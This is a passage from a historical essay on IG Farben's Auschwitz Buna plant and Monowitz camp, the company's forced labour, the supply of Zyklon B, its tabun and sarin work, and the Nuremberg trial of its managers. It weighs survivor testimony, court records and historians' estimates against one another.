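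The orders about labour came afterwards. Göring wrote to Himmler on 18 February. On 26 February Himmler ordered the removal of the town's Jews, to free housing for construction workers, and told SS leaders to help the project with prisoners "in every possible way". In a letter of 4 March, which the Nuernberg Military Tribunal reproduced, Krauch's office told Ambros that Himmler had acted "at my suggestion". Krauch was a government plenipotentiary but was also on the IG's payroll, so the suggestion is hard to attribute to the state alone.

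### Whether the camp drew the IG there

The Auschwitz-Birkenau Memorial and Museum's *IG Farben* lists the geology, the railway, the river and the nearby coal, lime and salt as reasons for choosing the site, but adds that the prospect of prisoner labour may have been decisive. An introductory text to the memoir of Tibor Wohl, a survivor, calls the camp the main reason, but it also dates the decision to 1939, which the records of the site search contradict. The Nuremberg judges thought the camp was an important factor but perhaps not the determining one. In Hayes's account, the decision to build the plant came first, and the resulting demand for labour alerted Himmler to the money he could make.

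The dates fit the judges' view best. Coal, water and the railway made Auschwitz the favourite in mid-January. By 10 February Santo was thinking about prisoners, and the decision seems to have come within the next week. The camp could therefore have been the deciding factor, especially as the governor's offer of cheap freight would have reduced the advantage of being near coal and lime. A record of Ambros comparing that offer with the camp would largely settle the matter.

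Historians also disagree about whose interests the site served. The Wollheim Memorial in Frankfurt, which commemorates the camp's prisoners, describes both views in a text quoted by the dictionary site PONS. Bernd C. Wagner shares Hayes's view that IG Farben gave way to the state to protect its Buna monopoly. Karl Heinz Roth and Florian Schmaltz think the site suited the company's long-term plans, because a plant designed for the hydrogenation, acetylene and plastics chemistry the company wanted could supply the army's oil, rubber and explosives as by-products.

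The cost supports Hayes and Wagner, since a company concerned only with money would have extended Hüls. But the IG was also buying coal mines in the region, and it planned to keep the plant running in peacetime and sell to the conquered East. It probably accepted Silesia because the state wanted the plant there, and then found good commercial reasons to build a large one. The IG itself chose Auschwitz as the site within Silesia, over the objections of a senior regional official.

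### The agreement with the SS

In March 1941 the IG and the SS agreed on a price of three marks a day for an unskilled prisoner and four for a skilled one. The SS kept the money. *I.G. Farben and the Buna-Monowitz Concentration Camp*, which accompanies an exhibition by the Fritz Bauer Institute in Frankfurt, estimates that the company paid about a third less for prisoners than the region's normal wage for free workers.

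At that price, a prisoner saved the company money only if he did more than two thirds as much work as a free labourer. Foremen had to report prisoners' output, and a man who produced less than 75 percent as much as a German worker could expect 10 to 25 blows with a stick. Hayes argues that hunger and inexperience cancelled out whatever firms saved on wages. This gave firms a reason to spend little on food and drive prisoners hard as long as they could replace them, and the IG could get replacements from a few kilometres away.

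The IG also traded the SS building materials for labourers and gravel, because it had allocations of steel, bricks and concrete and the camp did not. The SS used the materials to add a storey to most of the existing barracks. Hayes thinks Auschwitz might never have become the largest death camp if the IG had not built there and made this trade. He is describing consequences, since the SS planned Birkenau, the extermination camp next to the main one, only later that year.

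The company also got its land cheaply. The treasury had seized it from Polish owners without compensation. The authorities expelled the town's Jews to Sosnowiec and Chrzanów and sold their homes to the IG for its German staff. In a letter quoted by the Auschwitz-Birkenau Memorial and Museum, Ambros wrote to colleagues that "our new friendship with the SS is very fruitful".

### The camp at Monowitz

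At first the prisoners walked six or seven kilometres to the site from the main camp, and later they came by train. The plant's managers thought the journey wasted the prisoners' strength and working time, so they asked for a camp next to the works. Krauch said in a statement quoted by Alpha History that the proposal came from the Auschwitz plant, through Ambros and Bütefisch, and that the company's executive board accepted the estimate. Building began in June 1942 on the site of Monowice, a village whose Polish inhabitants the Germans had expelled. The first 600 prisoners arrived in October.

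A prisoner whose first working day was Christmas Eve 1942 testified that his group unloaded wagons of iron without food until three the next morning. Wohl, whose detachment dug cable trenches, remembered groups of four or five men pushing wagons of soil uphill while SS men and kapos (prisoners the SS had put in charge of others) beat them almost constantly.

The judges found that from the summer of 1942 SS guards had to stay outside the fence around the plant. The rule cannot have kept them all out, because Wohl and several British prisoners of war remembered SS violence at work. But the camp had few SS men for its size. *Monowitz*, an entry in a directory of Auschwitz subcamps, reports 439 in September 1944, when the camp held about 10,000 prisoners. Kapos and civilian foremen must have done much of the daily supervision.

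Norbert Jähne, an engineer at the plant and the son of one of the Nuremberg defendants, testified that the IG's foremen set the amount of work and that a kapo whose men fell short was beaten himself that evening, so he beat them first. His testimony is reprinted on the web page *I.G. Farben*. Some foremen also reported prisoners directly. Willy Berler, who had a fever, stopped for a moment's rest, and an IG foreman denounced him to a kapo. He received 25 blows that evening. There were exceptions. Joseph Schupack remembered a foreman from Leipzig named Kuss, who called out a warning whenever the SS came near. One day Kuss disappeared, and the prisoners heard that he had been shot.

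The judges gave the IG credit for supplying hot soup at midday at its own expense. The Fritz Bauer Institute describes this "Buna soup" as nettles, grass and other greens, sometimes with a potato, and almost worthless as food. Men doing heavy work lost two to four kilograms a week. Ambros visited the site 18 times between 1941 and 1944. According to the Nuernberg Military Tribunal, when a prosecutor asked him whether he had ever asked prisoners if they had enough to eat, he mentioned a graph of calories in the office of Walther Dürrfeld, who ran the construction.

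### The removal of prisoners who could not work

SS doctors regularly picked out prisoners who were too weak to work and sent them to the gas chambers at Birkenau. From April 1943 they selected only Jews, who by the last winter made up at least nine tenths of the camp's prisoners.

The SS did the killing, but the company helped decide when it happened. Camp rules allowed no more than 5 percent of prisoners on the sick list at once. Curt Posener, a prisoner who did administrative work for the IG, swore in 1947 that the site management often complained to the SS about sick men and demanded healthy replacements. He said that German foremen and office staff spoke openly about what this meant for the sick men, and that some foremen used it as a threat. The Fritz Bauer Institute also concludes that managers prompted selections when they thought output was falling.

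The managers may not have used the word "gas" in these requests, and Ambros swore after the war that they had thought Monowitz saved prisoners from a worse fate in the main camp. His claim is hard to reconcile with Posener's account. Even the judges, who were often generous to the defendants, found that rumours of the gassings were widespread on the site and that many prisoners worked until they collapsed because they feared selection.

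### How many prisoners died

The table shows how many prisoners the camp held in selected months, and how many the SS sent from the camp's infirmary to the main camp or Birkenau. All the figures come from the Fritz Bauer Institute.

| Month | Prisoners at Monowitz | Removed from the infirmary |
|---|---|---|
| November 1942 | 2,300 | 250 |
| January 1943 | 2,900 | 760 |
| July 1943 | 5,000 | 185 |
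| January 1944 | 7,000 | 730 |
| August 1944 | 11,500 | 130 |
| October 1944 | 9,800 | 385 |
| December 1944 | 10,500 | 10 |

In January 1943 the SS removed prisoners equal to a quarter of the camp's population. It removed about 8,000 from the infirmary over the whole period, but this figure is a poor guide to the number of deaths. Some of these prisoners went to the main camp and may have lived, while many prisoners outside this count died at work or were sent to Birkenau straight from their barracks. In October 1944 the SS selected and gassed around 2,000 prisoners from Monowitz, about five times the number it took from the infirmary that month. The camp's population fell by only 300 between September and October, so new arrivals must have replaced most of the dead.

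Hayes puts the best estimates of deaths before the January 1945 evacuation at 13,000 to 28,000 for the plant and the IG's nearby coal mines combined. The Fritz Bauer Institute gives 25,000 to 30,000 for Monowitz and describes 30,000 as the consensus of recent research. Survivors' estimates range from 23,000 to 40,000.

The estimates differ mainly because SS men and IG employees systematically destroyed records. Parts of the prisoner and death registers survive, but a count based on them would miss many people who died elsewhere. The higher figures include prisoners murdered at Birkenau after the SS had judged them unfit for work at Monowitz, and these deaths are the hardest to count.

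The Institute also gives an average life expectancy of three to four months, which seems too low for the camp as a whole. It would mean that a quarter to a third of the prisoners died every month. Given the monthly prisoner numbers, between 43,000 and 58,000 people would have died, more than in any of the estimates. The Institute's figure may be closer to the truth for new arrivals in the detachments with the heaviest work. A total of 30,000 deaths would still mean that roughly one prisoner in six died each month.

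On the evening of 18 January 1945, as the Red Army approached, the SS began marching about 10,000 prisoners west through the snow towards Gleiwitz, some 60 kilometres away. The SS shot those who fell behind. Primo Levi, an Italian chemist who had worked in one of the plant's laboratories, stayed behind in the infirmary with scarlet fever. He wrote that about 500 of the 800 people left there died before Soviet soldiers arrived on 27 January.

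By then the plant had been mass-producing methanol for 15 months but had made no rubber. The IG had planned to start Buna production in February 1945.

### Forced labour across the company

In October 1941 camp prisoners made up almost half the workforce at the Auschwitz site, 1,300 of 2,700 men. By November 1942 their share had fallen to about a tenth, with 2,300 prisoners at Monowitz and 20,555 other workers employed by the plant and its contractors. Fewer than 5,000 of those other workers were German. The foreign workers included people who had signed contracts, forced labourers mostly from Eastern Europe, and prisoners of war. Pay, food and housing depended on a worker's place in the Nazi racial order, with Jewish prisoners at the bottom.

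The IG used forced labourers and camp prisoners in at least 23 places, according to the Fritz Bauer Institute. The Nuernberg Military Tribunal found that the company's plant leaders all knew about this but had little room for initiative, because the state set their production targets and controlled the supply of workers. The judges viewed Auschwitz differently because it was a private project of the IG and its managers had asked for the labour.

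The type of worker mattered a great deal in the coal mines that supplied Auschwitz. The IG held a controlling interest in two of them, Fürstengrube and Janina, and at first used Poles and British prisoners of war there. The British resisted so strongly that they had to be withdrawn in 1943. That July, Dürrfeld and the camp commandant, Rudolf Höss, inspected the mines and agreed to use camp prisoners instead. The SS reckoned it could house 300 of them at Janina in quarters that had held 150 British prisoners.

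### What the IG could have declined

The IG proposed the Auschwitz site and the camp at Monowitz. It accepted a plant in Silesia, and forced foreign workers when the labour office no longer sent enough volunteers. Ambros told a Frankfurt court in the 1960s, in testimony transcribed as *Ambros Otto*, that the employment of prisoners was a matter for the labour office, but the letters of early 1941 show that the IG dealt with the SS directly. The Nuernberg Military Tribunal recorded a witness's statement that the managers at Auschwitz were not enthusiastic about using prisoners. This is believable, because starving men made poor builders, but the managers kept asking for more prisoners.

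It is hard to find out what happened to firms that refused camp labour. The judges believed the regime would have treated a refusal as sabotage. They based this on its decrees, its general use of terror, and evidence that Hitler would have liked to make an example of an IG manager, not on the experience of a firm that had refused. Hayes takes executives' fears seriously and lists men whom the regime removed or killed. It forced Ernst Poensgen out of the steel combine in 1942, and in 1944 it executed the head of an electricity company for predicting defeat. But the offences Hayes describes are defeatist remarks and alleged sabotage, not refusing to take prisoners.

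Hayes finds only one company, the builder Philipp Holzmann, that had made extensive use of ghetto or camp prisoners before the IG's deal. Volkswagen asked for a camp at its own factory later in 1941. Such arrangements remained unusual until late 1943, when the SS and the armaments ministry began to supply prisoners to industry on a large scale. In 1941, therefore, a company could usually avoid using camp labour by not asking for it. Refusing would have been riskier by 1944, but by then the IG had been using prisoners for three years.

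The IG also had some choice about how to treat the prisoners it used. Paul Herzberg, a survivor who testified in a compensation case in 1952, remembered a bookkeeping detachment of 50 to 70 Jewish prisoners picked by IG staff. These prisoners got well-made clothes, good shoes and clean bedding. The company fed them at midday, and they ate so well that they gave their camp soup away.

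## Zyklon B and nerve agents: pest control turned to killing

In the gas chambers at Birkenau, the SS killed prisoners from Monowitz who could no longer work. It used Zyklon B, a commercial pesticide sold by a company that the IG partly owned. The IG's own staff dealt with the prisoners at Monowitz every day, but several other firms stood between the IG and the gassings, so it is much harder to establish what its managers knew about them.

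Zyklon B was hydrogen cyanide, also called prussic acid, soaked into an absorbent material and sealed in tins. Once someone opened a tin, the poison escaped as a gas. Pest controllers used it in ships, mills and warehouses, and against the lice that spread typhus. *Degesch and Zyklon B* (Hayes, 2004) lists the product's main wartime uses as fumigating military quarters, uniforms, vehicles and food stores. The SS first used Zyklon B to murder prisoners at Auschwitz in September 1941. By the end of the war, the SS had killed about a million people with the gas, nearly all of them Jews.

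### How the tins reached Auschwitz

Degussa, a Frankfurt chemical company, owned the rights to Zyklon B and sold it through a subsidiary called Degesch. The IG and a smaller firm, Th. Goldschmidt, sold competing pesticides. In 1930 and 1931 Degussa let both buy into Degesch, which then sold pest-control products for all three. The IG and Degussa each held 42.5 percent of Degesch, and Goldschmidt held 15 percent.

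Two independent plants made Zyklon B, one in Dessau and the other in the Bohemian town of Kolin. The Nuremberg indictment incorrectly described the gas as "manufactured by Farben", though an IG plant at Uerdingen did supply a stabiliser, according to Evonik's *Degussa in the National Socialist Era*.

Degesch left most German sales to two distributors, who divided the country at the Elbe. Tesch & Stabenow of Hamburg, known as Testa, covered the east and had the exclusive right to supply the armed forces and the SS. It took the orders, and the makers shipped the tins directly to the customer. Sometimes the Auschwitz SS bypassed Testa and sent a truck to the Dessau works, according to an extract from the researcher Jean-Claude Pressac on the history site PHDN.

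Degesch also owned 55 percent of Testa, so the IG indirectly held about 23 percent of the distributor. The IG lost this stake in June 1942, when Testa's co-founder, Bruno Tesch, bought Degesch's shares and became sole owner. Most of the murders at Auschwitz took place after that.

### Why the sales figures looked ordinary

By 1940 Degesch was already supplying the Sachsenhausen camp with Zyklon B for fumigating clothes, so later orders from other camps looked like routine business. Testa's head bookkeeper gave British investigators a list of deliveries, which is attached to Tesch's *Statement at the trial of Bruno Tesch*. The table shows the list's 1943 figures beside rough average prisoner numbers from the *Report of Professor Robert Jan van Pelt*. Van Pelt, an architectural historian, wrote the report to answer Holocaust deniers in David Irving's London libel case.

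| Camp | Zyklon B from Testa, 1943 (kg) | Average number of prisoners | Grams per prisoner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auschwitz | 12,175 | 60,000 | 203 |
| Sachsenhausen | 2,914 | 40,000 | 73 |
| Neuengamme | 427 | 10,000 | 43 |
| Lublin (Majdanek) | 1,628 | 40,000 | 41 |

Auschwitz stands out, and the gap had been wider in 1942, when it received five times as much Zyklon B as Sachsenhausen for about the same number of prisoners. Delousing could explain the difference, because Auschwitz had a typhus epidemic that year and many of the barracks at Birkenau had no water supply and were almost impossible to keep free of lice. Majdanek, where the SS also murdered people with Zyklon B, received the least per prisoner of the four camps, so deliveries per prisoner were not a reliable sign of which camps had gas chambers.

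Van Pelt estimates that ordinary delousing could have used up to 9,000 of the roughly 12,000 kilograms of Zyklon B that Auschwitz received in 1943. Fumigating stolen clothing and railway wagons could account for perhaps another 1,300. The SS murdered about 250,000 people there with the gas that year, and he calculates that 250 to 500 kilograms would have been enough, at most about 4 percent of the camp's deliveries.

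The share was even smaller for the distributor, Testa. It sold a total of 119,458 kilograms of Zyklon B in 1943, according to Lernwerkstatt Neuengamme's *Das Geschäft mit Zyklon B* (2017), and the murders at Auschwitz required less than half a percent of that amount. Hayes puts the share across all sellers for the whole war at perhaps 1 percent.

BASF's *Chemical Warfare Agents and Zyklon B* goes further and argues that sales did not rise significantly after the killings began. That is doubtful for Testa, whose sales rose by half between 1942 and 1943. But about two thirds of the increase went to customers other than the armed forces, the SS and the camps, so the growth would not have suggested murder either.

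Auschwitz paid Testa less than 120,000 marks over the two years, under a third of what the IG had given the Nazis in February 1933. The IG therefore had almost nothing to gain financially from these sales, and its managers had little commercial reason to look closely at them.

### The warning agent and Gerstein's visit

Manufacturers normally added an irritant to Zyklon B to keep people from entering a fumigated building before the gas had cleared. German law required it, according to PHDN's *The Auschwitz Institution*, an extract from the psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton. He writes that sometime in 1943 Auschwitz began to receive tins without the irritant, with labels warning that it was missing. An order for such tins looks more suspicious than a large order, because a camp that wanted to kill lice had good reason to protect people returning to the barracks.

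Yet the missing irritant alone did not prove murder. Pressac dates the first deliveries without it to August 1942 and attributes them to a shortage of the irritant. A clerk at Dessau or Testa could have believed that explanation. Who asked for the change and what reason he gave mattered more.

In the summer of 1943 the SS officer Kurt Gerstein told Gerhard Peters, the manager of Degesch, what the gas was for. Peters described the meeting to the Nuremberg court, whose judgment the Mazal Library reproduces. Gerstein swore him to secrecy on pain of death, then told him about the extermination programme, which he said came from Hitler through Himmler. The two men discussed at length how well different killing methods worked, including Zyklon B. Peters later testified that he had thought the SS was ordering gas without the irritant for "humane" executions, so even by his own account he connected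 the missing irritant with killing people.

Peters went on supplying the SS. Degesch's surviving invoices to Gerstein, from February to May 1944, cover 2,370 kilograms of Zyklon B for Auschwitz and Oranienburg. Van Pelt thinks these shipments were separate from the camps' usual supply, a distinction that later became important to Peters's defence.

### Ownership, control and knowledge in court

The five best-known defendants differed in whether they owned part of a business, controlled what it sold, or knew what a customer did with the product.

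| Defendant | Ownership | Control over sales | Evidence of knowledge | Final outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bruno Tesch, head of Testa | 45 percent of Testa, then all of it from 1942 | Full | Testimony from three employees | Death sentence, 1946 |
| Karl Weinbacher, his deputy | None known; earned commission | Full when Tesch was away | Indirect only | Death sentence, 1946 |
| Joachim Drosihn, Testa's technical expert | None at the time | None shown | Disputed | Acquittal, 1946 |
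| Gerhard Peters, manager of Degesch | None known; on Degussa's payroll | Day-to-day management | His own admission | Acquittal, 1955 |
| Wilhelm Mann, chairman of Degesch's board | Represented the IG's 42.5 percent | Little in practice | None found | Acquittal, 1948 |

A British military court tried the three Testa men in Hamburg in March 1946. *The Zyklon B Case*, the official law report, shows how heavily the prosecution relied on Testa's former employees. Emil Sehm, a bookkeeper, said that in 1942 he had read a travel report by Tesch about a meeting with army leaders. According to the travel report, they told Tesch that burying Jews after mass shootings was becoming unhygienic and that there was a plan to kill Jews with prussic acid instead. They asked for his views, and he proposed releasing the gas in an enclosed space, as his firm did against vermin, and offered to train the SS. Sehm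 had copied out the details but burned his note the next day on a friend's advice. A second employee remembered a report saying that the gas could kill people. A stenographer, Anna Uenzelmann, said that Tesch told her around June 1942 that it was being used on human beings, and that he seemed as shocked as she was.

These accounts agree that Tesch knew about the killing but differ on what he did. If he had proposed the method, he would hardly have been shocked to hear of it. Tesch denied everything, and his lawyer asked why such a careful man would put a state secret in a file that any typist could open. The lawyer also argued that supplying a product with legitimate uses was no war crime, even if the supplier knew something of its misuse. The court rejected that defence by convicting him. Uenzelmann's testimony seems the most credible, because it was partly favourable to Tesch. Evonik and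 Hayes both accept that he knew.

The evidence against Weinbacher was much weaker. The judge advocate, who advised the court on the law, said nothing in writing or conversation directly showed that Weinbacher knew. The prosecution relied on his position, since he ran the firm for about 200 days a year and could read all its files. The court convicted him anyway, and the British hanged him and Tesch that May. The judge advocate advised that Drosihn could not be guilty, whatever he knew, if he could neither arrange nor prevent the deliveries.

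Peters had both control and knowledge, but he served little of his sentence. In 1949 a Frankfurt court gave him five years for contributing to manslaughter. According to the JTA news report *German Faces Trial for Supplying Gas to Nazi Extermination Camp*, several appeals and retrials followed, in which higher courts ruled that the crime was murder and the sentences too light. He eventually received six years. The courts then reopened the case because of a claim that Gerstein, who had turned against the killings, might have diverted or destroyed the gas.

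In May 1955 even the prosecutor asked for an acquittal. The judge agreed that nobody could prove Peters's shipments had reached the gas chambers, according to JTA's *Supplier of Cyanide Used in Killing Jews at Auschwitz Acquitted* (1955). Peters could have been guilty of helping an attempted murder, but a 1953 change to the penal code had removed that offence. Otto Wolken, a former Auschwitz prisoner, had testified that ambulances carried Degesch's tins from a basement to the gas chambers when new transports arrived. His testimony made diversion seem unlikely as a general explanation, but it could not show where each shipment had gone. The acquittal rested on the lack of proof about where the gas had gone and did not contradict Peters's admission about what he knew.

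Mann's case, part of the main trial of IG managers, depended on whether the IG ran Degesch or only owned shares in it. The IG's managing board supplied five of the eleven members of Degesch's board, and Degussa supplied four. On paper, this made the IG the strongest single shareholder. But the judges found that the board met rarely, received uninformative reports and left operations to Peters, under the general supervision of Degussa's executives. They also held that large deliveries to camps did not prove knowledge of murder, because crowded camps obviously needed insecticide.

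The finding depends partly on Peters, who swore that he had kept Gerstein's secret and that none of the IG defendants knew. He had a motive to say so, since breaking an oath to the SS was dangerous in 1943 and admitting it later could have implicated his superiors. But his testimony also incriminated him, and Hayes knows of no evidence that contradicts him about the IG. Diarmuid Jeffreys stresses in his history of the company that Mann regularly saw Degesch's accounts. These could have given Mann a reason to ask why Auschwitz needed so much Zyklon B, but they could not have shown him what it was used for.

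### From insecticides to tabun and sarin

The IG had no such uncertainty about the purpose of its nerve agents. Gerhard Schrader, a chemist at its Leverkusen works, was looking for new insecticides when he made tabun in December 1936. It killed insects extremely well, but a few weeks later a tiny accidental exposure left him and an assistant with dim vision and trouble breathing, and it became clear that tabun was far too dangerous for farmers.

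A 1935 decree required German companies to report inventions of possible military value. The IG reported tabun to the army, which invited Schrader to Berlin in 1937 to demonstrate it and then made the work secret. He moved to a laboratory at Elberfeld to continue his research, and in 1938 he and his colleagues found sarin, a more poisonous relative. Its name combines letters from the names of four men involved in its development, including Otto Ambros, who later chose the site of the IG's Auschwitz plant.

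The army paid for a factory at Dyhernfurth, near Breslau, and an IG subsidiary called Anorgana ran it. Between 1942 and early 1945 the factory made about 12,000 tons of tabun, partly with the forced labour of concentration camp prisoners. Sarin was made only in small quantities. The reporting decree legally required the IG to report Schrader's discovery, but the company went well beyond that by developing it further and running the factory.

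Germany never used either agent in battle. Of the reasons historians give, fear of retaliation is more convincing than the popular explanation that Hitler had himself been gassed in the First World War, since he allowed people to be gassed in the camps. In May 1942 Churchill publicly threatened to use gas on German cities if Germany used it against the Soviet Union. By the time Dyhernfurth had built up a large stock, the Allies were winning control of the air, and Germany did not have enough gas masks for its civilians.

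Hitler may also have believed that the Allies had nerve agents of their own. Ambros testified that when Hitler asked him about this in May 1943, he answered that other countries probably knew of tabun too. The Allies did not have tabun, so if Hitler believed him, an IG manager's mistake helped to prevent its use. But Ambros told this story while on trial, and it made him look like a restraining influence. Germany also had reason to fear retaliation even without Allied nerve agents, because Britain and the United States already had large stocks of older poison gases and the bombers to deliver them.

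## The Nuremberg trial and the question of who was responsible

Ambros told his story about Hitler and tabun at Nuremberg, where American judges tried him and 22 other IG managers. The prosecutors had to prove what each man knew and did, not just that the company had armed Germany or worked prisoners to death. The judges therefore had to decide how much these managers could have refused.

The indictment of 3 May 1947 named 24 men, who were the members of the 1945 managing board, Carl Krauch, and four less senior employees. One was too ill to stand trial. The court sat for 152 days and took evidence from 189 witnesses. According to the official introduction to the record, held by Legal Tools, the case was the third largest at Nuremberg and one of three against industrialists, alongside the Flick and Krupp cases. A history of the IG from Berghahn Books lists the judges as Curtis Shake, formerly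 of the Indiana Supreme Court; James Morris, of the North Dakota Supreme Court; and Paul Hebert, dean of the law school at Louisiana State University.

All the defendants faced four charges: planning and waging aggressive war, plundering occupied countries, using slave labour, and conspiring to start the war. The slave labour charge also covered Zyklon B and medical experiments on prisoners. Three men faced a fifth charge, membership of the SS. The judges convicted nobody of aggressive war, conspiracy or SS membership.

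| Defendants | Convicted of | Sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Otto Ambros, Walther Dürrfeld | Slave labour | 8 years |
| Fritz ter Meer | Plunder and slave labour | 7 years |
| Carl Krauch, Heinrich Bütefisch | Slave labour | 6 years |
| Georg von Schnitzler | Plunder | 5 years |
| Hermann Schmitz | Plunder | 4 years |
| Max Ilgner | Plunder | 3 years |
| Ernst Bürgin, Paul Haefliger, Heinrich Oster | Plunder | 2 years |
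| Friedrich Jähne, Hans Kugler | Plunder | 1½ years |
| Fritz Gajewski, Heinrich Gattineau, Erich von der Heyde, Heinrich Hörlein, August von Knieriem, Hans Kühne, Carl Lautenschläger, Wilhelm Mann, Christian Schneider, Carl Wurster | Nothing | Acquitted |

The five men guilty of slave labour received seven years on average, and the eight guilty only of plunder received about two and a half. (The United Nations War Crimes Commission's *Law Reports of Trials of War Criminals* (1949) gives seven years as the longest sentence and counts one plunder conviction too few.)

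### Why arming Germany was not a crime

The main Nuremberg trial of 1945–46 had made it hard to convict anyone of aggressive war. The tribunal acquitted Hjalmar Schacht, who had been central to rearmament, because "rearmament of itself is not criminal". The prosecutors therefore had to show that the IG's managers knew Hitler meant to attack other countries. Hitler had disclosed his plans at four secret meetings between November 1937 and November 1939, and none of the defendants had attended any of them.

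The best evidence concerned Krauch. In April 1939 he sent Göring a long report on oil, rubber, light metals, explosives and poison gas. He wrote that Germany and its allies must become "equal to the efforts of practically the rest of the world". The prosecutors thought a man who wrote this must have known war was coming.

The judges read the report differently. Krauch's oil and rubber programmes ran until 1943, and he included peacetime oil needs for that year, so they saw little sign that he expected an attack on Poland within months. He also wrote of "defensive warfare". They concluded that he thought Germany was encircled and would probably have to fight at some point, and that this was far from knowing about a plan to start a war.

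Some of the US Military Tribunal's reasoning at Nuremberg is weaker. It held that the managers were not military experts and that nobody had proved they knew how well armed Germany's neighbours were. But Krauch's report compared German targets with British and French figures, so he knew a good deal about the balance, at least in raw materials and explosives. That knowledge also helps his defence, because he reported that Britain and France could already make more explosives than Germany planned to.

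The bluntest evidence came from von Schnitzler, who had told interrogators that by the summer of 1939 the IG "well knew" Hitler had decided to invade Poland if it refused his demands. He gave 45 statements in captivity and later corrected some of them. The judges thought he was telling his questioners what they wanted to hear. The judges also refused to use his statements against the other defendants, because he never testified in court, where their lawyers could have questioned him.

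Ter Meer's business decisions, however, are good evidence that he did not expect war with Britain and France in September 1939. The IG and Britain's Imperial Chemical Industries founded a dye plant together near Manchester in April 1938 and were still building it in the last days of August 1939. In July 1939 the IG decided to start making medicines in France, and ter Meer was planning an autumn trip to the United States to discuss tests of Buna tyres. These decisions are weaker evidence of whether he expected a war with Poland alone, or a larger one a few years later.

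The prosecutors also argued that the managers had waged aggressive war by supplying the war effort after the fighting began. The judges replied that this reasoning would also make criminals of the farmer who grew more food for the army and the housewife who saved fat for munitions. The earlier court had convicted only men who planned or led the war. It had acquitted even Albert Speer, the armaments minister, on this charge, so the judges could hardly convict the men who ran factories under him.

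Hebert followed precedent in agreeing to the acquittals, but he filed a separate opinion in December 1948 that was much harsher in tone. He called the company's record "ugly" and thought other judges could as easily have convicted on the same evidence. He suspected that the prosecutors had lost vital evidence because some of the defendants had ordered company files destroyed. In his view the managers certainly knew they were preparing for a possible war and showed "reckless disregard of the consequences". He wanted international law to make such recklessness a crime.

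### Plunder in Poland, Norway and France

The plunder charge concerned property in occupied countries, which the Hague Regulations of 1907 protect. The prosecutors argued that taking over a country's industry was a crime against that country even if the owners agreed to sell, but the judges held that a purchase was criminal only if the buyer used the occupation to force the owner's consent. They also held that paying a fair price did not excuse the force. They excluded the IG's acquisitions in Austria and the Sudetenland because Germany had taken both without a war, so the Regulations did not apply.

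On 7 September 1939, six days after Germany invaded Poland, the IG's von Schnitzler wired Berlin about four Polish dye factories that he expected Germany to capture. A week later he asked the economics ministry to put the IG in charge of three of them. He recommended permanently closing one, Wola, which belonged to a Jewish family named Szpilfogel. The ministry agreed to appoint the IG's men as managers but warned that this gave the company no prior right to buy the factories. The IG had equipment from Wola and another plant, Winnica, shipped to its works in Germany. In November 1941, after Himmler had decided in its favour, it bought the state-owned Boruta works.

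In Norway the German state took the lead. Göring wanted aluminium for aircraft, and his officials planned to use the plants of Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian company with French majority owners. The IG joined the scheme and pressed for the largest share it could get. Norsk Hydro issued new shares at a meeting its French owners could not attend, and the German authorities refused the owners the currency to buy any. The IG and others bought the shares, which left the French owners with a minority.

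The judges found the worst coercion in France. After the armistice of 1940 the IG deliberately put off talks with the three main French dye makers, while the occupation authorities withheld licences and raw materials at its request. When the French companies were desperate enough to ask for a meeting, von Schnitzler, ter Meer and Kugler told them that the old cartel agreements were void and that the IG wanted control of their industry. A German ambassador warned them that they might fare worse under a peace treaty. The French companies held out for months, then gave the IG 51 percent of a new company, Francolor. The IG paid in its own shares, which the French could sell only to one another.

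The IG put similar pressure on Rhône-Poulenc, a French drug maker, but the judges acquitted on that charge. Rhône-Poulenc's main plants were in the part of France that Germany had not yet occupied, so the army could not seize them, and the judges did not consider the threat to cut off raw materials enough to convict. The distinction is narrow, because the IG had also pressured the dye makers mainly by withholding raw materials.

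These cases bear on whether the IG was an instrument of the state. The US Military Tribunal Nuremberg found that in most of these acquisitions "the initiative was Farben's". In Poland the ministry was more cautious than the company, and in Lorraine the German administrator refused to promise the IG an oxygen plant it wanted to buy. Fear of the regime cannot explain why the company asked for its competitors' factories, though it may help to explain why the IG built a factory where the state wanted one.

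### The defence that refusal was impossible

On the slave labour charge, the managers pleaded necessity, arguing that they had no real choice. The state could send a manager who broke its labour rules to a concentration camp or have him executed. The judges largely accepted this defence, applying the test from the main Nuremberg trial of "whether moral choice was in fact possible".

The IG Farben judges looked to the Flick case, decided in 1947, for the limits of the necessity defence. Most of Flick's managers had escaped conviction for slave labour by pleading necessity. Flick and his colleague Bernhard Weiss were convicted because Weiss, with Flick's approval, had sought orders for more freight cars than the state required and then obtained Russian prisoners of war to build them. From this and a French case, the judges concluded that a man loses the defence if he helped to create the order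 he was obeying, went further than it required, or acted on his own initiative.

Under this rule, the judges distinguished Auschwitz and its coal mines, for which the IG had sought prisoners, from nearly everything else the company had done. They convicted the three men most directly responsible, Ambros, Bütefisch and Dürrfeld. Krauch had allocated forced workers to Auschwitz and other chemical plants. In January 1944, while defending his office against a rival, he had praised "the initiative displayed by my staff in the procurement of labor", which made it hard to argue that he had shown no initiative.

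Ter Meer's own testimony helped convict him. He said that Rudolf Höss, the commandant, had preferred to keep prisoners working inside the camp rather than send them to the building site. The judges inferred that the SS had not forced these workers on the IG and that someone at the company must have asked for them. Ter Meer was Ambros's superior, and he chaired the technical committee that paid for the camp at Monowitz.

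The judges acquitted of slave labour all eight other members of that committee who had voted on the same spending. The director of the committee's office testified that they "certainly knew" the IG employed camp prisoners, and that they had approved money for barracks for 160,000 foreign workers. But the judges saw no proof that they knew Ambros and his colleagues had sought prisoners. Schmitz, who headed the company, had twice told the supervisory board that foreigners and prisoners of war were filling in for missing workers. The judges acquitted him too, because he had played no part in recruiting or allocating these replacements.

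One incident in the judgment casts doubt on the defence that any resistance would have brought terrible punishment. When the Gestapo decided to hang five Russians publicly at the IG's Bitterfeld works to frighten the others, the plant's managers protested and refused to cooperate. The judges credited them with taking "no little risk" and mentioned no reprisal. The incident suggests that managers could sometimes refuse, but it does not disprove the defence, because refusing to help with a hanging is different from refusing a whole class of workers.

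The charge about medical experiments failed because the prosecutors could not prove that the defendants knew about them. SS doctors had infected healthy prisoners with typhus and given them IG drugs, and many died. The doctors' reports to the company used the word *Versuch*, which can mean either "experiment" or "test". The prosecutors said the word should have alerted the managers, while the defence said it referred to ordinary trials on people who were already ill. The judges gave the defendants the benefit of the doubt, partly because the IG had stopped sending drugs to these doctors once it suspected them.

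### Hebert's case against the whole board

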